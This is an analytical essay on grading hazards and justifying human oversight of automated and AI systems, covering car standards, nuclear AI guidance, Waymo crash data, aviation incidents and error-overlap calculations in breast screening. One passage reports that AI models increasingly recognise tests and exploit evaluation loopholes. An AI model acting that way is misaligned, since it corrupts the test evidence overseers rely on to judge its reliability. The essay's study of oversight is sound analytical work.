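When engineers cannot estimate a failure rate, they often grade the hazard instead and demand stronger evidence for higher grades. ISO 26262, the car electronics standard, bases the grade on three scores. Severity runs from S1, for light injuries, to S3, for probably fatal ones. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

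The three scores determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. For these classes, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the scores. A total of ten, the maximum, gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Below seven, the manufacturer's ordinary quality control is enough. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is a typical ASIL D hazard, while headlight failure is usually B.

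None of the scores measures how likely the part is to fail. Exposure depends on how common the driving situation is, so a brake fault that matters only on ice has low exposure in a warm country, however often the fault occurs. The grade determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and test the system, and engineers can assign it before the system exists.

The controllability score already assumes a human response. A fault scored S3 and E4 is ASIL B if nearly every driver could deal with it, but ASIL D if many could not. The expected response can therefore lower the grade by two levels, which makes Monkhouse's doubts about inattentive drivers especially important. If a car maker has relied on the driver's response to lower the grade, its safety case should not also count that response as a separate layer of protection.

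### Grading AI in nuclear plants

The *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the safety consultancy Adelard, concentrates on AI in the systems that measure and control a plant. It grades these systems in two tables, one for autonomy and one for the consequences of failure.

For autonomy, the grade is low if the AI only provides information or advice, medium if it has limited control, and high if it is fully autonomous. Adelard stresses that these grades are relative and do not measure absolute risk. An advisory system could be very dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision.

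The other table combines the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with how easily someone or something would notice the failure:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failure | Low | Medium | High |

A detectable failure is one that conventional monitoring equipment would easily pick up or that would be obvious to a person watching. Undetectable failures include plausible but wrong answers, which may go unnoticed until they affect other parts of the plant. Adelard says that human oversight can help detect some failures, but that designers cannot assume an operator will step in, because some failures will look just like normal output.

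Adelard left frequency out because it may be hard to determine for AI. Failure rates are especially hard to estimate for inputs unlike the system's training data, such as the unfamiliar radiation meter. They may also change when engineers retrain the system on data from the plant. Leaving frequency out avoids false precision, but a classifier that misplaces 2% of dangerous items then gets the same grade as one that misplaces 0.01%. The grade can help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but it cannot show that a risk is tolerable.

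In the waste cell, a robot that sorts by itself gets a high grade for autonomy. If an operator must approve each placement, the robot becomes advisory and the grade falls to low. But if the screen shows only the outside of a plastic case, the operator will probably approve the same wrong drum that the robot would have chosen by itself. The consequence table partly corrects for this, since the error remains undetectable and the consequence grade stays at medium or high. An assessor who used only the autonomy table would credit the operator with a risk reduction that might not exist.

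Adelard built its scheme on an earlier one in *Considerations for developing Artificial Intelligence systems in nuclear applications*, published by the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators in 2024. The regulators' grid classifies an AI system by its autonomy and the significance of its failure. Two classifiers with equal autonomy and equally serious consequences of failure would share a square in that grid, even if one fails by producing no label and the other by producing a confident wrong label. Adelard's consequence table would separate them. Adelard kept its categories compatible with the grid so that ONR could use either.

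Neither scheme is a finished method for approving AI. Adelard describes the British nuclear industry as still early in its first phase, and recommends testing assurance techniques on systems with limited control at most before trying them on fully autonomous ones. It also opposes sorting systems into fixed levels of difficulty, because the difficulty depends on how well engineers can understand and check the particular AI, and research may change that quickly.

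### "As safe as a human"

When a machine's failure rate is unknown, another approach is to compare the machine with the people it replaces. A driverless car would be acceptable if it caused no more harm than human drivers do. This standard is easy to explain and seems fair to everyone else on the road.

Human performance may have little to do with tolerable risk, however. If people sorting the hypothetical site's waste by hand also put one dangerous item in 50 into the wrong drum, the classifier would be as safe as they are but would still exceed the site's limit by a factor of 200.

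Thieme and colleagues report that participants in the 2022 workshop also expected driverless cars to need an enormous amount of time to cover enough miles for a sound comparison. One alternative is to check whether the machine acts as a good operator would. That is easier where people follow set procedures, as in a nuclear power plant, than on the road, where driving varies with age, experience and country.

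They also worried that a comparison with today's accidents would miss new dangers, such as lost connections, hacking and unexpected interactions between subsystems. An autonomous fleet might have fewer accidents on an average day but risk a much worse disaster. Since greater safety is one reason to build autonomous systems, requiring them only to match people could lose much of the benefit. The public may also tolerate fewer accidents from machines than from people.

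### Driverless cars and human drivers

The objection about mileage is much weaker than it was in 2022. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) announces the results of a smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers.

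Companies must report any contact involving an automated car, while human drivers often don't report a scrape. To make the crashes comparable, the institute's researchers read the descriptions of 736 public-road crashes and kept the 22% that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates per million miles, shown below beside Waymo's own figures.

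| | IIHS: police-reportable crashes | Waymo: crashes with any injury | Waymo: crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million | 271.3 million |
| Driverless rate per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Human rate per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 | 0.21 |
| Reduction | 68% | 82% | 95% |
| Approximate 95% limits on the reduction | 60–76% | 79–85% | 85–99% |

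The limits in the last row come from a standard calculation on the number of driverless crashes, which treats the human rate as exact. The range is wider for serious crashes than for all injury crashes because Waymo's figures imply only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone is still very unlikely to explain differences this large. The limits do not account for errors in the human benchmark, which could matter more than chance.

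Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records for passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of crashes that drivers never report. Without that correction, the reduction in these crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo made no such correction for serious crashes.

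ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo's own figures show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The IIHS and Waymo comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, so both can be right, but whether a car counts as "safer than a human", and by how much, depends on what the researchers count.

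Factors other than better driving may explain some of the difference. Robotaxis often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people are exposed to harm (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo did not use freeways during the institute's study period, so the results do not apply to freeway driving. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. In the same article, safety researcher Phil Koopman warns that overall figures can understate unusual failures, minor incidents and traffic jams. For example, a table of injuries would not have included the robotaxis that blocked a San Francisco street for hours in 2022.

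A low rate of fatal crashes is harder to demonstrate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. By the 3/n bound, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show a rate below one per 100 million miles. That is more than Waymo's total of 271 million miles, and any fatal crash would raise the requirement.

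More miles would not fully resolve the workshop's concern about rare disasters either. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, but a faulty software update could introduce the same mistake in thousands of cars overnight. The bound assumes that failures are independent, and miles driven before the update would be weak evidence about how the cars behave after it. For ordinary crashes on city streets, though, there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver.

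### Britain's careful and competent driver

British law sets a higher safety standard for self-driving vehicles than the average driver meets. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles*. The consultation argues that the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless, so a car that matches a careful driver should already improve road safety.

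The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier considered two other standards: being as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer than the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. The department chose to require that the vehicles be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver. It said that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that imposing one could delay vehicles that would save lives.

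In the draft, the department describes a careful driver through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and adapting to the weather. It sets no numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because small British trials will not produce enough data for a statistically sound result in the short to medium term, and some police forces' collision records are unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

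Assessors can check behaviour before a vehicle enters service, in simulation, on a track or on the road. Vehicles that behave like careful drivers will not necessarily be as safe collectively as careful drivers, although the department expects them to be. If a car handles 1,000 independent and representative test situations without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% per situation by the 3/n bound, and a car in city traffic meets many situations a day.

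The draft also affects how a company could use American crash data in Britain. Any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and circumstances, and the drivers should be sufficiently representative of sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. Waymo's benchmark of average American drivers would not meet that description, and nobody has published a crash rate for the careful and competent driver.

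The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In June, the British Insurance Brokers' Association expected the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027 (BIBA, 2026). Once vehicles are in service, the Secretary of State for Transport must report every year on how safely they perform.

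## The argument for keeping a person in the decision

Managers who cannot show that their machine errs rarely enough can improve it, put barriers around it or give up the task. They can also have a person approve, watch or override some of its decisions. The argument for involving a person has six premises:

1. The decision can cause serious harm.
2. Nobody can show that the machine errs rarely enough.
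3. A person would catch enough of its errors.
4. That person has the time, information and authority to act.
5. Involving the person adds less risk than it removes.
6. No other practicable safeguard does as well without a person.

If all six premises are true, a person should take part in the decision. That obligation comes from the ALARP rule, but none of the premises mentions cost, so a human check could satisfy all six and still be too expensive to require. Premises 3, 4 and 6 can largely be settled by measuring how many errors people catch, how fast they react, and how well a wall or an automatic cut-out would do the same job. Premises 1, 2 and 5 also depend on what analysts count as serious harm, proof and added risk.

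### Particular decisions

The robot in the invented waste cell decides which item to lift next, how tightly to grip it and which drum to put it in. The six premises may all hold for the choice of drum when an item could be a battery, but not for the robot's other decisions. The argument would then support having a person check the choice of drum for those items, but not having a person supervise the whole robot.

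The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. When the robot chooses which of two paper towels to lift first, premise 1 is false, because neither choice can hurt anyone. Premise 4 is false for a car's airbag, which has to fire within a few hundredths of a second of an impact, long before a driver could approve it. Premise 6 is false for a crane in a nuclear store that might run a drum into the end wall, because a steel stop on the rail prevents that without anyone watching. A decision can still be dangerous when the argument fails. An airbag that fires by mistake can injure someone, but the remedy has to be something other than a person's approval.

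Recent guidance on AI also ties oversight to individual decisions. AI agents carry out long chains of actions, and nobody can approve every one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that people decide at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and only monitor the others.

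### Serious harm, and harm that nobody can undo

Premise 1 is perhaps too easy to accept, because an analyst with enough imagination can connect almost any decision with a death. For example, the paper towel might be covering a damaged battery, which the next item then crushes. If a possible death were enough to require approval, the operator would have to approve all 10,000 placements a year, nearly all of them harmless. The premise therefore needs a threshold that considers likelihood as well as severity. Batteries in the combustible drum meet that threshold, since one in 100 starts a fire and some of those fires spread.

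The premise matters more when nobody can undo the harm. If an error is easy to correct, the machine can act without waiting, and a person can look for the error afterwards. In the waste cell, someone could lift a misplaced battery out of an open drum the next morning if it had not already caught fire. Once the site has filled the drum with cement and sealed it, removing the battery means cutting the drum open. A good point for a human decision is therefore just before the site fills and seals the drum. If each drum held 50 items, the operator would release 200 drums a year instead of approving 10,000 placements, but would need a picture of every item because the top layer hides the rest.

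Waiting for a person can also cause irreversible harm. At Warsaw, the A320's pilots could not recover the runway they had used before the reverse thrust came on. A damaged battery may ignite on the sorting table while the robot waits for an operator to return from lunch. An analyst who considers only what happens if the machine acts wrongly will overlook the harm caused by delay.

Premise 1 also leaves out harms that are small each time but large in total. Suppose a fleet of delivery vans regularly passes cyclists slightly too closely. No single pass would justify asking a person for approval, yet over millions of passes some cyclists will be hit. For such cases, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a person "over the loop", who sets the machine's objectives and reviews its overall results. One person can oversee a large fleet this way, but will be late to notice harm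 to an individual.

### Errors that nobody can rule out

Premise 2 concerns evidence. A machine may be good enough before anyone can prove it. At the waste site, the proof could take 300 years. Until someone has better evidence, the operator is a precaution against what people at the site don't know about the machine.

Premise 2 fails where the evidence exists, as it does for Waymo's ordinary crashes on city streets. A regulator who accepts the average driver as the standard could not use this argument to require a safety driver on account of those crashes. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, which amounts to rechecking premise 2 periodically. Such rechecking is practical only for modest targets.

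A critic may object that the argument holds the machine to a standard of proof that the person could not meet. In ten years the operator would encounter only about 20 dangerous misplacements. Even if they caught every one, their long-run miss rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n bound. If the operator were the only safeguard, they would need to miss no more than one in 200. The objection is sound if the site relies on the operator alone, but it is weaker if the site divides the target among several independent safeguards and tests the operator with planted errors instead of waiting for real ones.

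A person seems to have the clearest advantage over a machine in situations that the designers did not foresee. No test set contains these situations, and the machine has no rule for them. For example, a technician who has changed the battery in a radiation meter would know not to label the meter "plastic".

But people may be poorly prepared for these situations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least ready for rare events and for tasks that need deep familiarity, where oversight matters most. The specialists whose discussions Thieme and colleagues summarise likewise said that operators who seldom take part in normal work may respond less well to a surprise than people who run a conventional system every day. The technician recognises the meter after years of handling meters, but a successor who has only watched the robot's screen may mistake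 it for a piece of plastic, as the classifier does.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was at 37,000 feet when its computers put it into a dive. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the dive to a faulty sensor unit and a gap in the flight control software.

The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An aircraft can stall if this angle gets too high, so the computers pushed the nose down when the reading was high. To protect against a faulty unit, the computers compared all three readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two strayed from the others, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings as valid. This worked for almost every fault, but it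 failed if one false spike started the hold and another was present when it ended. On Flight 72, the second spike read 50.6 degrees, and the computers took the angle to be 26 degrees and commanded a dive.

The first unit had begun sending false data two minutes earlier. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control amid false stall and overspeed warnings. When the nose dropped, he pulled back on the stick at once, but according to the ATSB the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It then behaved normally, and he brought it back to 37,000 feet after it had descended 690 feet. A second, milder dive began less than three minutes after the first. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

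The crew could not silence the warnings, and fault messages replaced one another so quickly that the display meant to guide them was of little use. They feared another dive and diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. The captain flew there by hand on the standby instruments and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

### What one rescue can prove

Flight 72 shows that people can cope with a computer error that the manufacturer did not foresee. Airbus's safety assessment had identified the dangerous outcome, a false high reading that leads to a dive, but had missed the sequence of spikes that produced it. The crew had no procedure for the situation and received no message to switch off the faulty part of the unit. Investigators judged that the captain responded to both dives promptly and pulled back by the right amount. Pulling too hard would have thrown people around the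 cabin more violently.

The flight does not prove that a person can prevent this kind of harm. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, told AIN (2017), an aviation news service, that for a moment he was "basically a passenger". The dive threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling before the stick had any effect. Seat belts made a large difference in those two seconds. Hospitals treated 7% of the people known to be wearing one, 32% of those known to be seated without one, and 52% of those out of their seats.

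The incident also does not prove that the aircraft would have crashed without the pilots. The ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely. The command to dive lasted less than two seconds and was close to the strongest the two protective functions could give. After the second dive, the computers switched to a mode without the protection that had misfired. The captain's quick reaction limited the descent, and somebody still had to choose an airport and land with several systems out of order, but the investigators did not claim that the pilots had saved 315 lives.

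One success also gives almost no information about a success rate. An observer with no prior opinion, using the kind of Bayesian calculation that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software, would give the next crew in a similar position a two in three chance of recovering. A single failure would lower that to one in two. That failure came eight months later, in June 2009, when another A330, Air France Flight 447, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. AeroSafety World (2012) attributes the crash to blocked speed sensors, excessive control inputs and confusion in the cockpit.

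*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how hard the aircraft made it for that crew to understand what was happening. After the autopilot disconnected, one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle of attack became so extreme that the computers rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Even the figure of one in two is not a usable estimate, because both flights are famous for how they ended. A real estimate would need to include every occasion on which a crew faced a serious computer or sensor error, even the forgotten ones.

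Two lesser-known flights with the same sensor fault show more clearly when a person helps. In September 2006, two years before the dives, the same unit on the same aircraft failed in the same way, and the crew took 30 minutes to switch off the faulty part. By luck, no dive occurred in that time. When a different Qantas A330 developed the fault in December 2008, Airbus had already issued a procedure for it, and the crew switched the part off in 28 seconds. Pilots were a far better safeguard once somebody had foreseen the situation and written down what to do. Airbus later redesigned the software so that the spikes could no longer cause a dive, and pilots no longer had to prevent one.

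Flight 72 is also an awkward case for premise 2. The dive was the only one of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 0.36 per ten million hours. The ATSB found this acceptable for an event of that severity, for which the guidance nominally allowed up to one per ten million hours. On these figures, the machine erred rarely enough. But a rate estimated from a single event is uncertain, and its 95% upper bound is about 1.7 per ten million hours, which is above the limit.

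### Risks the person adds

A person who can correct a machine can also overrule it when it is right. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a valve jammed open and let cooling water drain from the reactor. The automatic system started auxiliary pumps, but the operators switched them off because their instruments suggested there was too much water. More than a third of the core melted. Elish points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so premise 5 failed there largely because premise 4 had failed.

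A simple formula shows how accurate an overseer has to be. Let *e* be the share of decisions the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the person corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the person wrongly changes. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the person helps only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

With the invented classifier's 2% error rate, even an operator who corrected every error would do more harm than good by wrongly moving more than about 2% of the correctly placed dangerous items. If the supplier cut the error rate to one in 10,000, that limit would fall to about one in 10,000, which would be hard for anyone to meet. As the machine improves, premise 5 becomes harder to satisfy, even if the operator works as well as before.

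The site can weaken this objection by limiting what the operator may do. If the operator can only send an item to the tray for doubtful items, a wrong override cannot put a battery in the combustible drum. But an operator who can only refuse cannot help when the situation calls for a positive action, as it did for the Qantas captain.

Where there is radiation, refusing a placement can create its own risk. Although the operator can approve placements from outside the cell without exposing anyone, a worker may have to enter the cell to deal with an awkward item that was refused. Suppose the operator wrongly refuses 1% of the year's 10,000 proposals, and one refused item in ten requires an entry. Workers would then enter a radioactive area ten times a year, while the two misplacements that the operator is there to stop would cause a fire only once in 50 years. Whether the exchange is worthwhile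 depends on the dose per entry and how bad the fire would be, so it cannot be judged from a safety case that leaves out the entries.

Physical intervention can cause damage directly. On a turboprop flight in 2014, the captain took hold of the controls while the first officer was still using them. The ATSB found that their combined pull exceeded the aircraft's load limit. The violent movements that followed seriously damaged the tail and broke a cabin crew member's leg. The captain was overriding a colleague rather than a computer, but the same problem can arise when a driver and a lane-keeping system both steer.

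Moving the overseer to a safe distance requires a communication link, which can fail or be attacked. Participants in Thieme and colleagues' workshop gave the example of autonomous ships, which a hostile state or terrorists might target to cut off a country's supplies. How much an attacker could do depends on what the link lets the operator do. If the waste operator can only approve or refuse the robot's proposals, an intruder could approve the robot's mistakes or stop the work, but if the operator can choose any drum, an intruder could put every battery in the wrong one.

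None of these risks defeats premise 5 in general, but they make the person's net effect depend on details such as the layout of a control room, the options on a screen and the quality of the machine. An analyst has to assess this effect for each decision, and again when the machine changes.

### Human oversight of general-purpose AI

The six premises apply somewhat differently to general-purpose AI, which can do tasks as different as writing software and advising on a contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) assesses such systems, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries. It makes no policy recommendations and covers evidence only up to December 2025.

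The report lists a human in the loop among the useful safeguards for high-stakes applications. It supports premise 2 as well, finding that developers could reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. It also found that testing had become less reliable, because models more commonly distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a perfect score is weak evidence of its error rate in real use, however many items the test contains.

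Bengio and colleagues object that human oversight is often too slow, that human errors can compound, and that people are prone to automation bias. AI agents make these problems worse because they act by themselves, leaving people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. The report therefore strengthens premise 2 but weakens premises 3 and 4. This is uncomfortable but consistent, since autonomy makes oversight both more necessary and more difficult. The report's general answer is to layer several imperfect safeguards, and a person can be one of them.

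*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, goes further and calls human oversight of many general-purpose AI tasks incoherent. With a narrow tool, the person only has to judge whether the output makes sense in a wider context. A general-purpose system takes over the analysis itself, so checking it properly takes the time and expertise that the police force hoped to save. This argument is persuasive for a summary of a thousand pages of evidence, which nobody can verify without reading the pages. It is weaker where checking an output takes much less work than producing it. A detective can look up a single quoted sentence in a minute, even if the system had to search the whole file to find it. The objection barely applies to the invented waste classifier, which is a narrow tool.

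### Safety and responsibility

People also want a human in the decision because somebody must answer for the result. This argument is separate from reducing risk, since a concrete wall reduces risk without being accountable, and a manager can be accountable for a machine they have never touched. If the law required a signature for each placement in the waste cell, a clerk could satisfy it by signing without looking, without stopping any batteries. Thieme and colleagues warn against designing an operator's role around legal requirements alone, such as a rule that someone must be present for liability.

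Elish objects that the person kept in the decision may end up taking the blame for a system they could not control. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator. After Three Mile Island, newspapers blamed human error in their headlines and left the poor design of the control room to the end of the article. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving.

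Elish does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong, or that blame always falls on them. In her counterexample, the press blamed the computer after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press. It shows that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. The danger for safety is that a company that can blame a human overseer has less reason to repair the machine.

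*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An overseer with real control therefore needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. During the first dive, the Qantas captain could sense and decide, but for two seconds he could not intervene. The operators at Three Mile Island were able to intervene but couldn't tell what the water level was. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that oversight should be judged by its effect, not by whether a named reviewer exists.

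The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for "meaningful human control" that offer a way to keep responsibility without creating a crumple zone. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or running the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires someone at the controls. An engineer who finished work on the system a year earlier may have meaningful control, even though an operator with a button may not.

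Suppose the operator in the waste cell sees only the outside of a plastic case, has no way of knowing about the battery, and approves the wrong drum. The engineer who wrote the list of categories may have known that radiation meters fit none of them, and the manager who declined to pay for a second camera knew what the screen left out. On this account, those two are mainly responsible. If nobody at the site understood the gap, the tracing condition fails, and the right response is to stop the robot until somebody does, rather than look for the person who signed the approval.

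This reply incorporates Elish's criticism of nominal overseers and moves responsibility to people who had some control. It does not replace the safety argument, because a site could meet both conditions, with a classifier that follows its designers' intentions and an engineer who willingly answers for it, and still put two batteries a year in the wrong drum.

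## How much risk a human check removes

Premise 3, that a person would catch enough of the machine's errors, is a claim about numbers. Suppose an operator outside the invented waste cell approves or refuses every placement. A dangerous item then reaches the wrong drum only if the classifier picks that drum and the operator approves it. The expected number of such misplacements a year is

*N* × *e* × *m*

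where *N* is the number of dangerous items a year, *e* is the share of them that the machine gets wrong, and *m* is the share of those errors that the person misses. In the waste cell, the limit of 0.01 misplacements a year requires *m* to be no more than 0.5%.

The miss rate *m* covers only the dangerous items that the classifier has got wrong. Many of these will be crushed, dirty or half hidden, so a person will find them hard to recognise too, and *m* may be far above the operator's average miss rate for dangerous items. The site's managers may know that average from training exercises and could easily use it for *m* by mistake.

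### Easy and hard items

Suppose 90 of the year's 100 dangerous items are easy to recognise and 10 are hard. The table gives invented error rates for the classifier and for a person who judges each item without seeing the classifier's label.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items a year | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Classifier's error rate | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Classifier's errors a year | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 |
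| Person's miss rate | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Errors a year that get past both | 0.045 | 0.605 | 0.65 |

More than half of the classifier's errors involve hard items, and the person misses 55% of those errors. Overall, the person misses 32.5% of the classifier's errors, so 0.65 a year get through. The check therefore reduces misplacements by a factor of three and leaves them at 65 times the limit. If the person's errors were independent of the classifier's, the person would miss only 10% of the classifier's errors, and 0.2 a year would get through, a reduction by a factor of ten.

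The same result has another form, which separates the effect of shared difficulty. Let *p* be the classifier's chance of getting a particular item wrong, *q* the person's chance of missing it, and *h* the person's average miss rate. The chance that a dangerous item gets past both is

*e* × *h* + cov(*p*, *q*)

The covariance, cov(*p*, *q*), is the average of (*p* − *e*) × (*q* − *h*) over all dangerous items. It is positive when the items that are unusually hard for the machine are also unusually hard for the person. In the waste cell it is 0.9 × (−0.01) × (−0.05) + 0.1 × 0.09 × 0.45, or 0.0045. The product of the averages is only 0.002, so shared difficulty accounts for most of the remaining risk. The two add up to 0.0065 per item, which again gives 0.65 errors a year.

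Average error rates alone are a poor guide to how much risk a check removes. A classifier that errs on 2% of items and a person who misses 10% could have no errors in common, or the person could miss every item the classifier gets wrong. In the second case, both of the classifier's errors each year would get through, and the person's salary would be spent without reducing this risk.

The covariance can also be negative. A person who missed 11% of the easy items and 1% of the hard ones would still miss 10% overall, but would let through only 0.11 classifier errors a year. Someone with years of experience handling radiation meters might come closer to this pattern, as might an interlock that senses metal instead of relying on the item's appearance. When choosing a checker, the site should therefore consider whether its mistakes differ from the classifier's, as well as how many it makes.

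### Errors within a class

The calculation assumes that the classifier and the person err independently within each class. Among hard items, for example, the person is no more likely to miss one that the classifier got wrong than one it got right.

This assumption fails if the class still mixes very different items. Suppose one of the ten hard items each year is a radiation meter with a hidden battery, and the classifier and the person both always miss it. On the other nine hard items, the classifier makes 0.1 errors a year and the person misses half. The classifier's error rate on hard items is still 11% and the person's is still 55%, but the number of errors that get past both rises from 0.65 to about 1.1 a year. An analyst who never separated the meters from the other hard items would not see this extra risk.

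Automation bias can also undermine the assumption, because it makes the person's miss rate depend on the classifier's label. Testing the person working alone will not reveal this effect.

Shared difficulty also affects which improvements are worth making. If training stopped the operator from missing any easy items, their average miss rate would fall from 10% to 5.5%, but the number of errors that get through would fall only from 0.65 to about 0.6 a year. A second camera that cut the miss rate on hard items from 55% to 20% would lower the average less, to 6.5%, but would reduce the errors that get through to about 0.27 a year.

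Adding a second operator with the same strengths and weaknesses would remove fewer errors than the average miss rates suggest. Two such operators, each missing 10% on average, would let through about 0.33 errors a year, compared with the 0.02 calculated from the average rates, because each of them misses more than half of the hard items. The 0.33 figure still assumes that the second operator does not know what the first one decided.

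### Computer aids in breast screening

This way of analysing a person and a machine comes from Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. Engineers had already used similar mathematics to study backup computers that fail on the same inputs. Strigini and his colleagues applied it to breast screening, where clinicians called readers examine X-rays and decide whether to recall a patient for more tests. A computer tool marks areas the reader should examine, in case the reader has missed them.

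They began with a model in which the reader and the tool search the X-ray separately, and the signs of a cancer go unexamined only if both overlook them. The probability of this is the product of the two average miss rates plus their covariance. But they doubted that the model described real readers, who may not notice and judge a feature in separate steps, and may judge it differently because the tool has marked it.

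Their second model allows for any such influence. It uses the reader's miss rate in two situations, when the tool has marked the cancer and when it has not:

P(reader misses) = P(tool right) × P(reader misses if tool right) + P(tool wrong) × P(reader misses if tool wrong)

They applied the formula to easy and difficult cancers separately, with hypothetical but realistic numbers:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
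|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in everyday screening | 90% | 10% |
| Tool's miss rate | 7% | 41% |
| Reader's miss rate if the tool is right | 14% | 40% |
| Reader's miss rate if the tool is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| Reader's overall miss rate | 14.3% | 60.5% |

In this example, readers with the tool miss 18.9% of all cancers. Making the tool ten times more reliable on easy cancers reduces this only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cancers when the tool is wrong as when it is right. The same improvement on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%, although only a tenth of all cancers are difficult. With a perfect tool, readers would still miss 16.6%, because they sometimes dismiss a cancer that the tool has marked.

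The model also lets analysts adjust trial results. Fewer than 1% of screened patients have cancer, so researchers include a much higher proportion of cancers in a trial to keep it short. If analysts know the miss rate for each class of case, they can recalculate the overall miss rate using the proportions found in everyday screening. This works only if readers behave the same way when cancers are rare.

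### What the readers missed

An earlier British trial compared 50 readers with and without a tool called R2 ImageChecker and found no significant difference in their average performance, but it included few cancers that the tool had missed. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers examined the cases with the tool's marks, and 19 others did so without them. The table shows the share of cancers that the readers failed to recall.

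| | Readers without the tool | Readers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marked the cancer (10 cancers) | 10% | 19% |
| Tool marked only other areas (11 cancers) | 34% | 47% |
| Tool marked nothing (9 cancers) | 54% | 79% |
| All 30 cancers | 32% | 48% |

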